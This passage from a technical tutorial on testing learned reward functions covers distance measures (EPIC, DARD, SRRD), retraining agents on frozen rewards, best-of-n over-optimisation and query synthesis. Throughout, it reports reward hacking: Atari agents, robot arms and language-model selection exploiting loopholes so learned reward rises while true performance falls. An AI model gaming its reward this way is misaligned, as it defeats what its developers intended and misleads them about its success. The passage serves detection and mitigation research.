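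If $X$ and $Y$ are the true and learned returns of whole episodes, this is *episode return correlation*, or ERC. Over the corridor and the long way round, the true returns are 6 and 4 and so are the learned ones. The correlation is 1 and the distance 0. Over all four routes, equally weighted, the true returns are 6, 4, 0 and 0, with a mean of 2.5, and the learned returns are 6, 4, 8 and 0, with a mean of 4.5. Multiplying the deviations from the two means and adding up gives 7. The squared deviations add up to 27 and 35, so

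$$\rho=\frac{7}{\sqrt{27\times 35}}\approx 0.23,\qquad D_\rho\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-0.23}{2}}\approx 0.62.$$

Both calculations use the same learned reward but different *coverage distributions*, meaning the set of behaviours and the weight each one gets. Adding standing still to the first two routes would leave the distance at 0, since the learned reward is correct for that behaviour too. Adding the display room with a weight of 1%, and splitting the rest equally among the other three, gives a distance of about 0.16, even though an agent that optimizes this reward will choose the display room every time.

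### Regret and reward weights

Regret directly measures how much true reward is lost by optimising the learned reward. In the house example, it is 6 when the door is open, whatever weights the tester chooses. But computing regret normally requires training an agent, which takes a lot of computation, and a poorly trained agent can make a good reward look bad. Regret also depends on the environment, since relocking the door reduces it to zero without improving the learned reward.

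Robotics researchers often compare the rewards' parameters instead. Many robot rewards are weighted sums of features, such as path length and closeness to people, so a tester can measure the angle between the true and learned weights. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) shows how this can mislead. Its simulated vehicle trades a short path against a smooth one, and the user weights both at 0.5. The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to the user's weights, each with an *alignment* (the cosine of the angle) of 0.98. On one task, the first estimate loses 0.08 of true reward and the second loses 0.52. When the goal is elsewhere, the first loses 0.17 and the second loses nothing.

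Wilde and Alonso-Mora then compared random weights in three robot tasks: navigation, driving and serving drinks. The average correlation between alignment and the share of the best possible reward that the robot earned was only 0.41 to 0.45, and in some cases the correlation was negative. Small changes to the weights often leave the planned path unchanged until one suddenly switches it to the other side of an obstacle. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large whenever alignment is less than perfect.

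Regret measured in one instance of a task didn't transfer well to another. The correlation between relative reward in the two instances averaged 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. Testing in several environments is therefore much better than testing in one, and a measure that compares the reward functions directly would also be useful.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

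Gleave and colleagues designed such a measure, the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC). It compares the rewards of single transitions, meaning steps from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to a state $s'$, and requires no trained agent. Before making the comparison, it removes differences that don't affect the optimal policy.

One such difference is scale. Another is *potential shaping*, which engineers often use to speed up learning. Imagine that every spot in the house has a height, and that the robot earns a bonus for any height it gains and pays for any it loses. Whichever way it walks from the start to the goal, the total bonus is the difference in height between the two. Every route that arrives gets the same amount, so their order stays the same. In general, shaping replaces $R$ with

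$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ plays the part of height. Along a trajectory of $T$ steps the terms in the middle cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change where it starts, and over an endless run with $\gamma$ below 1 the term for the last state shrinks to nothing. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the optimal policy in some environment.

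EPIC removes shaping by *canonicalisation*, which converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m(s')-m(s)-\gamma\,\bar m.$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. Starting and landing states come independently from the same distribution. A high potential at $s$ lowers the reward of the step and $m(s)$ by the same amount, so subtracting $m(s)$ from the reward cancels it. The potential at $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes what remains.

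For example, suppose a world has two rooms, A and B. The true reward is 0 everywhere, the potential is 0 in A and 10 in B, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After shaping, going from A to B earns 9, going back earns −10, staying in A earns 0 and staying in B earns −1. Averaged over going and staying, the shaped reward is 4.5 from A and −5.5 from B, and the overall average is −0.5. The canonical reward for going from A to B is then 9 + 0.9 × (−5.5) − 4.5 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0, the same as before shaping.

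Finally, EPIC draws transitions from the coverage distribution and computes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards.

In a test where an agent accelerates along a line towards a target, EPIC gave pairs of equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001. ERC gave one such pair 0.56, because the agent's starting position varied and so shaping added a different amount to each episode. Gleave and colleagues' other baseline, NPEC, searches for the shaped and rescaled version of one reward that is closest to the other. It gave 0.58 because the search was inaccurate. Computing the NPEC distances took 31 hours, compared with less than two for EPIC.

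EPIC ignores constant differences between rewards, which can hide errors in tasks that end. In the house, the learned reward with 2 extra points on every tick makes standing still the best choice. EPIC would still give it a distance of 0, because it differs from the true reward by a constant on every recorded transition. A tester can prevent this by treating the end of an episode as a state the agent stays in forever, with reward 0 under both functions, and including that state in the data.

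### PointMaze and the mirage

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on learned rewards in PointMaze, the small maze whose wall moves between training and test. They learned one reward by regression on reward labels, one from pairwise comparisons, and two with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. All the data came from the true reward. They also wrote a reward by hand, Mirage, to make the measures give misleading results. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal.

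The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true one under three coverage distributions, and the average true return of new agents trained on it in each maze. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Random policy | Expert | Mixture | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
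| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order under each coverage distribution. It also separates the two that train good agents from the two that don't, even in the maze where none of them was learned. The baselines are less consistent. The ERC distance of the states-only AIRL reward was 22 times that of the comparison reward under random coverage, but only about 1.5 times under expert coverage.

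However, the distance did not correctly rank the good rewards by performance. The comparison reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but it did better in the unseen maze, where both outperformed the true reward. With so few rewards tested, the experiment supports little more than using EPIC to catch bad ones.

With the wrong coverage, a bad reward such as Mirage can look good. The expert never goes near the false goal, so under expert coverage Mirage looks as good as the true reward. Random movement rarely gets there either, and under random coverage Mirage looks better than any of the learned rewards. Only the mixture reveals the flaw, because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the path. For this reason, Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. A tester who suspects a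 particular loophole should add trajectories that reach it, just as the house test needs some through the display room.

Some later researchers have used narrower coverage. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measured rewards that several methods had revised repeatedly, sampling transitions only from a competent policy. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on a set of robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Narrow coverage may partly explain these weak correlations. But a reward can also be far from the true one and still train a good agent in a particular environment. In a small grid from Gleave and colleagues' experiments, two rewards with an EPIC distance of 0.27 have the same optimal policy as long as the agent never slips. If it might slip, one of them makes it keep away from a cliff and the other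 doesn't. EPIC distance reflects that difference, which a benchmark without slipping can't detect.

### Impossible transitions

Canonicalisation pairs up states at random, so it needs the reward for going straight from any state to any other. For a household robot, that includes teleporting from the kitchen to the attic. A hand-written reward can give a sensible value for this, but a neural network has never been trained on such a move, so its output is likely to be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that these values can ruin the comparison.

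Their alternative, the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* or DARD, uses a model of how the environment works to choose the transitions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,m_T(s')-m_T(s)-\gamma\,k(s,s').$$

The average $m_T(x)$ now covers only states the agent could reach from $x$ in one step, and $k(s,s')$ is the average reward for going from a state reachable from $s$ to one reachable from $s'$. Shaping still cancels. The last term may still include rewards for moving between two states that no single action connects, but those states are close together.

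Wulfe and colleagues tried both measures in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. To check their diagnosis, they wrote a reward that was right on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Agents trained on it did very well. DARD gave it a distance of 0 in both environments, while EPIC gave 0.642 and 0.529 with coverage from a random policy. The results for learned rewards, with the same coverage, were:

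| Environment and reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranks the reward that trained a much worse agent as closer to the true reward. DARD ranks the two correctly, but their distances differ by only 0.014, even though one agent's return was less than half the other's. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC rates a usable regression reward as nearly unrelated to the true one. When Wulfe and colleagues trained that reward on scrambled transitions like those EPIC uses, its EPIC distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, which is strong evidence that EPIC's use of impossible transitions caused the high distance.

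DARD can react to noise where all nearby transitions have similar rewards, and Wulfe and colleagues found that this made it unsuitable for PointMaze. Skalse and colleagues constructed a cycle of three states in which two rewards agree on every possible transition but have a DARD distance above zero. They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, where DARD's correlation with regret (0.782) was barely higher than EPIC's (0.778). But no network had learned those rewards, so their values on impossible transitions were no less reliable than their other values.

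Skalse and colleagues' own measure reached 0.856. It removes shaping by subtracting the expected return of a fixed policy starting in each state. It also ignores differences in how reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes if the average is the same. In larger environments, a tester has to estimate these expected returns. In Reacher, sampling noise raised the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy from 0 to about 0.9, on a scale that ends at 2. The measure still ranked the test rewards as expected, so in such cases the ranking is more trustworthy than the distance itself.

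The choice between EPIC and DARD depends partly on which transitions count as impossible. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions because some may become possible later. The agent will never be able to teleport to the attic, but it could walk through the display room if somebody unlocked the door. If the model describes the house with the door locked, DARD can fail to detect the missing vase term. The tester should therefore use a model of the places where the agent might work, with the door open, and make sure the coverage distribution includes the route through the display room.

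### When few transitions are available

Sometimes the tester has only a log of transitions with their rewards and can't compute the reward for others. Even a 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 different transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC leaves some of the shaping in place when transitions are missing. They took a constant reward on eight states, added random shaping and canonicalised it 1,000 times. The result never varied when every transition was available, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

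The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) computes its averages from the states that follow one another in the log, and adds four more terms to cancel the shaping that remains. Tests on 20-by-20 versions of a grid and Bouncing Balls compared samples of a reward and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. SRRD approached 0 with much less data than EPIC or DARD. When agents could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

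Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, in seven domains including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and more accurate than DARD, again significantly, in 24. This shows that SRRD recognises similar rewards in messy data, but not that it predicts regret. A tester who can query both rewards freely needs SRRD less, because missing values are no longer a problem, although unreliable values still are.

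### Which measure to use

| Question | Measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward rank new examples of familiar behaviour correctly? | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Labelled pairs |
| How well does it match a person's ranking when nobody can write down the true reward? | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Ranked behaviours with the same starting conditions |
| Do the rewards agree about a chosen set of whole behaviours? | Episode return correlation | Returns from a fixed start, including unwanted behaviour |
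| Might the reward fail if the environment changes in unknown ways? | EPIC | Both rewards, broad coverage and sensible values on unusual transitions |
| Is a neural reward sound where the physics will stay the same? | DARD | A good model of the environment the agent will work in |
| Are two rewards similar, judging by a small log? | SRRD | Recorded transitions and their rewards |
| How much will an agent lose in this environment? | Regret | The true reward and a well-trained agent |

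When a simulator is available, it makes sense to compute each learned reward's distance from the true one first, then train agents only on the rewards that pass. Gleave and colleagues likewise suggest reporting EPIC alongside results from trained agents, not in place of them. The report should describe the coverage distribution in enough detail for readers to notice what it leaves out.

When a reward model scores a language model's responses, adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change their ranking, but it can distort a correlation computed across prompts. If the reward model adds 5 points to every answer about cooking but none to answers about law, a tester who pools the answers will find an error that doesn't affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest. Subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its responses, separately for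 the learned and true rewards, removes this error, provided both averages cover the same responses.

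## Training new agents on the frozen reward

A distance can indicate that a learned reward is wrong, but it doesn't show what an agent will do with that reward. A tester can find out directly by no longer updating the reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney and colleagues call such an agent a *relearner*. If the learned reward captures the task, a relearner should do about as well as the original agent, which trained while the reward was still changing.

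### Running the test

1. Freeze the learned reward, including any rescaling that the program applies to its output.
2. Train a new agent on it, starting from random weights. As a control, train another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps.
3. Score both agents by the true reward, and record the learned and true returns throughout training.
4. Repeat with other random seeds, for the reward learning as well as for the relearners.
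5. Change the algorithm, the size of the agent or the environment, one at a time.

Training five new agents on one reward shows how reliable that reward is, but judging the method that produced it requires testing several rewards. The tester should also look at every run separately. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a test with a frozen reward model in which one agent drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. The other runs were unaffected, so the average hardly changed.

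A larger, more capable agent may find errors in the reward that a smaller one misses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, larger agents sometimes earned less true reward than smaller ones, and in some environments their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. So when a small agent passes the test, that is weak evidence that a larger one would.

### Why a relearner can fail where the original agent succeeds

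In the usual training loop, the learned reward changes along with the agent. Early on it has to separate bad attempts from slightly better ones, and later good attempts from very good ones. By then the original agent no longer makes beginner's mistakes, so it isn't affected if the reward scores them wrongly. A relearner gets only the final version of the reward and starts out making those mistakes.

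Relearners also explore different places from the original robot. Suppose the door to the display room had been open all along, but the original robot found the corridor first and kept to it, so nobody saw a clip of the display room. A relearner that wanders in at random gets a learned return of 8 and keeps going back.

McKinney and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns true reward for running forwards and loses a little for effort. They learned every reward from 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, with artificial labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model. They varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for totals of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

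More training made the original agents better and the relearners worse. Anyone who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the longest training, which produced the worst rewards for training new agents.

The clips support McKinney and colleagues' suspicion that the data lacked mediocre behaviour. Clips from an 8-million-step run mostly showed behaviour with a high true reward, while clips from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range of true reward. A direct test of this explanation would be to add mediocre clips to the data from the long runs and check whether the relearners' performance recovers.

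On a 10-by-10 grid with one goal, however, training the original agent for longer did not hurt the relearners, even though the reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the original agent either finds the best policy under each version of the reward or fails to explore at all, so a gradual decline is unlikely.

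Their other main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid called "stay inside". A wall with a gap two squares wide divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent earns true reward for staying in the inner one. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than the original agent, and almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then used the average of five networks, an *ensemble*, which other researchers had used to estimate how uncertain a learned reward is. With the ensemble, every relearner did at least as well as its original agent. The original agents' returns hardly changed, so they did not reveal the improvement.

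The original agents had spent most of their time in the inner room, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer one. A network's output there is largely arbitrary, and some square may get a higher reward than anything in the inner room. A relearner can then maximise the learned reward by going to that square and staying there. Averaging five networks helps because they are unlikely to all make the same large error in the same place. If their errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average error would be $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of a single network's.

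Networks trained on the same data often share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of language reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. McKinney and colleagues themselves warn that a remedy that works on a small grid may not work at a larger scale.

### Loopholes in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already run a shorter version of this test on nine games. They learned rewards from expert demonstrations and 6,800 comparisons with artificial labels based on the game score. For each game, they froze the reward from their most successful run and trained new agents on it for 50 million steps.

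The new agents did not do significantly better than agents from the usual loop in any game, even though they had a finished reward from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their return under the learned reward kept rising while their game score fell sharply, because they had found loopholes in the reward.

Before this test, the learned and true rewards had agreed reasonably well on the original agents' play in most games, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. They agreed less closely over 25 steps, which Ibarz and colleagues think made the learned rewards exploitable in games where an agent can profit from badly timed rewards. Comparisons also provide little information about the size of rewards, because the label is the same whether a clip worth 10 is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100.

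Some learned rewards still work when reused. *DrS* (2024) learns rewards for multi-stage robot tasks and evaluates them mainly by training new agents from scratch. In another experiment, it took the policy left over from reward learning and fine-tuned it on new tasks, and the learned reward worked slightly better than one written by engineers.

### Success and failure can rise together

A rising success rate can hide a fault in the reward. In *CriticHack* (2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using frozen reward models that score camera images. They fine-tuned an existing policy, so this was not strictly a relearner test, but they repeated the training several times and included a control. The table shows the changes in percentage points from the starting policy, which succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1%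 of the time.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's task-completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the arm opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

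Robometer's AUC was 0.85 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.54, close to guessing, for separating successes from attempts on the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failed attempts achieved very little and were easy to recognise, so it was hard to tell from that figure that Robometer did poorly on wrong drawers.

The mathematics of training explains why both outcomes grew. If a penalty keeps the new policy close to the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy under the learned reward $\hat R$ is

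$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{\hat R(\tau)/\lambda},$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scores well above an attempt that achieves nothing, and training replaces some of those attempts with it.

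Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training. In a task where the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that failure from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they named, but did not raise it in the other two. A tester can therefore sort the starting policy's attempts into kinds, compare their average scores and look for bad kinds that score above the rest. After training, the tester should count the attempts of each kind again, as well as the successes.

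### What the reward responds to

Another way to anticipate failures is to look at which parts of the input affect the learned reward. Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) using saliency maps, which show how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each part of an image. They trained reward networks directly on the true reward of an expert's transitions, which should be easier than learning from comparisons.

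In one gridworld, a goal appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it. The map showed that the network's output depended almost entirely on the state after the move, whereas the true reward also depends on the state before it, which shows where the goal was. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible and 1 if it isn't. They tested this by constructing transitions that never occur in the game. The output was close to 1 with no goal on the grid and close to 0 with two goals, even when the agent had just reached one.

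New agents trained on this reward in a grid that always has two goals still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching one goal now scored about 0, but moving around with both in view scored slightly less, so reaching a goal was still the better option. This reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals.

The Atari game Seaquest gave a similar result. The network was looking mainly at the score display, which changes as soon as the player earns a point. Hiding the display made its output much noisier. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network looked at the ball instead. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents with and without the display:

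| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

With the display hidden in Seaquest, the score of agents trained on the learned reward fell from 712 to 540, but control agents trained on the true reward lost even more. The learned reward therefore did relatively better with the display hidden, though without the control the drop would have looked like a result of relying on the display. So a saliency map can suggest changes to a test domain, such as adding the object that deletes goals, but it can't predict whether a new agent trained on the learned reward will fail there.

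### A bad reward or a bad optimiser

When a relearner earns a low true return, either the learned reward is wrong or the training has failed. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) gives a simple check, which is to use the learned reward to score both the agent's own trajectory $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ and a clearly better trajectory $\tau_{\text{good}}$.

- If $\hat R(\tau_{\text{good}})>\hat R(\tau_{\text{agent}})$, the reward ranks the two correctly and the optimiser failed to find the better one.
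- If $\hat R(\tau_{\text{good}})\le\hat R(\tau_{\text{agent}})$, the reward is at fault, and better training won't help.

In Ng's example, a helicopter has to land with its engine off, and a human pilot's landing serves as the good trajectory. The good trajectory only has to be better than the agent's, not optimal. For a relearner, the original agent's best runs are a convenient choice. Where chance affects the outcome, the tester should compare averages over many runs from the same starting states.

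In the house with the door open, a relearner that breaks the vase gets a learned return of 8, while taking the corridor gets 6, so the reward is at fault. If the relearner stands still instead, its learned return is 0 and the optimiser is at fault by this check, even though the reward still lacks the vase term. Finding the optimiser at fault therefore doesn't show that the reward is correct, and the tester should improve the training and run the test again.

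A flawed reward and poor training are easy to confuse without checking whether the agent's behaviour is optimal under the reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, lets students change the reward for falling into a pit on a grid. At +20, jumping into the nearest pit is optimal, and the agent learned to do so in all ten runs. At +5 it isn't optimal, but a poorly trained agent heads for the pit anyway. The tool's creators at first mistook the second case for reward hacking.

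A reward that ranks finished behaviour correctly but is difficult to learn from is harder to diagnose. If the door is locked and standing still wrongly earns 5, the corridor still scores higher, at 6, so by this check the optimiser is at fault. But if the same algorithm finds the corridor in the control, where it trains on the true reward, the learned reward is making the task harder. This may explain the HalfCheetah failures.

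### Best-of-n selection

Training a new language model from scratch for every reward model would take far too much compute. *Best-of-n selection* optimises against a reward model with less compute. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt from an existing model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. The method always finds the highest-scoring candidate, so a bad choice can't result from a failure to optimise. But since the candidates come from a model that is already competent, the method reveals little about how the reward would guide an untrained one.

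The four routes through the house show what can happen. Draw $n$ of them at random, without repeats, and keep the one with the highest learned return:

| $n$ | Average learned return | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 |

A little selection raises the true reward, because it mostly removes candidates that stand still. More selection makes it more likely that one of the candidates goes to the display room. That candidate is always selected, and the true reward falls. This rise and fall is called *over-optimisation*.

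One large pool of responses gives the whole curve. If a pool of $N$ responses runs from the lowest learned reward to the highest, and $R_{(i)}$ is the true reward of the response in place $i$, the average true reward of the best of $n$ is

$$\bar R(n)=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,R_{(i)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that response $i$ has the highest learned reward in a random group of $n$.

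Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure such curves carefully. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human, so its scores counted as the true reward. It labelled comparisons for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. To measure pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is

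$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 1.8 for $n=16$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in true reward fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, where it held.

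Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true reward, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The experiment does not model any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

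More recent work found that extra data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70-billion-parameter model stand in for the human and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used the reward models to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest true reward this selection could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. This formula fitted far better than linear or square-root growth, but for the smallest reward model it fitted hardly better than $\log M$.

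Over-optimisation also still affects highly ranked reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, tested six of them on mathematics and programming problems with 10,000 responses each. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out. With few samples the higher average decides which answer wins, while with many samples the widest spread does. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, wrong answers catch up after roughly $n^\star$ samples, with

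$$\ln n^\star=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviations 0.5 apart, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the averages are only 1 point apart, it is about 7. Because the result is so sensitive, a tester should measure the curve and use the formula only as a rough guide.

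As $n$ grows, the true reward can rise and then fall, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, so testing a single $n$ can be misleading. Best-of-n can still be worth using despite over-optimisation. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions about both models, best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is an optimal way to win pairwise comparisons.

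### Keeping the agent and discarding the reward

If the original agent works, its developers could keep it and discard the reward, and a relearner's behaviour would then hardly matter. McKinney and colleagues accept this for anyone who only needs a passable policy in the training environment. But in the house, a robot that has settled on the corridor and no longer learns will keep using the corridor after somebody unlocks the door.

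The Atari results also support this view. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward. When people kept labelling new clips during training, an agent that found a loophole soon produced clips of it, and the new labels corrected the reward. Gao and colleagues calculate that, under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds with fresh feedback adds $\beta d\ln k$ to the final true reward. But fresh feedback only works if people can recognise the exploit and label it before it does serious damage.

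McKinney and colleagues reply that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has learned a policy, not a reward. That is a fair point about terminology, but it won't matter to someone whose robot already works. Their practical argument, that people may want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different kind of agent, is stronger. Language model developers do something similar when they use an old reward model to train a new model or to do best-of-n selection.

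Discarding the reward also can't undo over-optimisation that has already happened, and over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these models' win rates.

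A failed relearner test is therefore not enough reason to withdraw an agent that works and has stopped learning. But anyone who wants to train another agent on the same frozen reward, or resume training the old one on it, should repair the reward first.

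## Composing hypothetical behaviours for a person to label

Fixing a learned reward requires labels for the behaviour it scores wrongly, but an agent may never produce that behaviour on its own. A robot that always takes the corridor won't produce a clip of the display room, and few owners would let it break vases to get one. Reddy and colleagues avoid this problem with *ReQueST* (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which uses a learned model of the environment to compose behaviour for a person to label.

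### How a round of ReQueST works

1. Record an agent that moves at random, and train a model to predict where episodes start and what each action leads to.
2. Fit a first reward to a few labelled demonstrations, which can be mediocre.
3. Search for a trajectory that would be especially useful to have labelled.
4. Ask a person to label every step of it as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Refit the reward to all the labels and return to step 3, until the person is satisfied with what the reward favours and avoids.

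The finished agent plans with the same model. It compares possible sequences of actions, starts the one with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again.

The model from the first step also says how plausible a whole trajectory $\tau$ is:

$$p(\tau)\propto p(s_0)\prod_{t}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

If the states are images, a network first compresses each one to a short list of numbers (32 per frame in the racing game described below). The search then adjusts those numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

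The reward is a classifier. Several networks, trained on the same labels from different random seeds, each give probabilities for the three labels, and the learned reward uses their average $p$:

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c}p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c.$$

In one experiment, $R_c$ was 1 for good steps, 0 for neutral steps and −10 for unsafe steps. A step with a 90% probability of being good and a 10% probability of being unsafe then scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent would choose a neutral step instead.

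### Four acquisition functions

An *acquisition function* scores how useful a label for a given behaviour would be. Ideally it would measure how much better the agent would perform after learning from the label. Nobody can calculate that in a realistic task, because it depends on every trajectory the agent might take in an environment the tester may not know yet. Reddy and colleagues use four simpler functions and, in every round, compose one trajectory for each function.

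The first, $J_u$, looks for disagreement between the $m$ networks. At each step of the trajectory, the disagreement is

$$d=\frac1m\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i\,\|\,p),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far network $i$'s label probabilities $p_i$ are from the average $p$. $J_u(\tau)$ is the mean of $d$ over all the steps.

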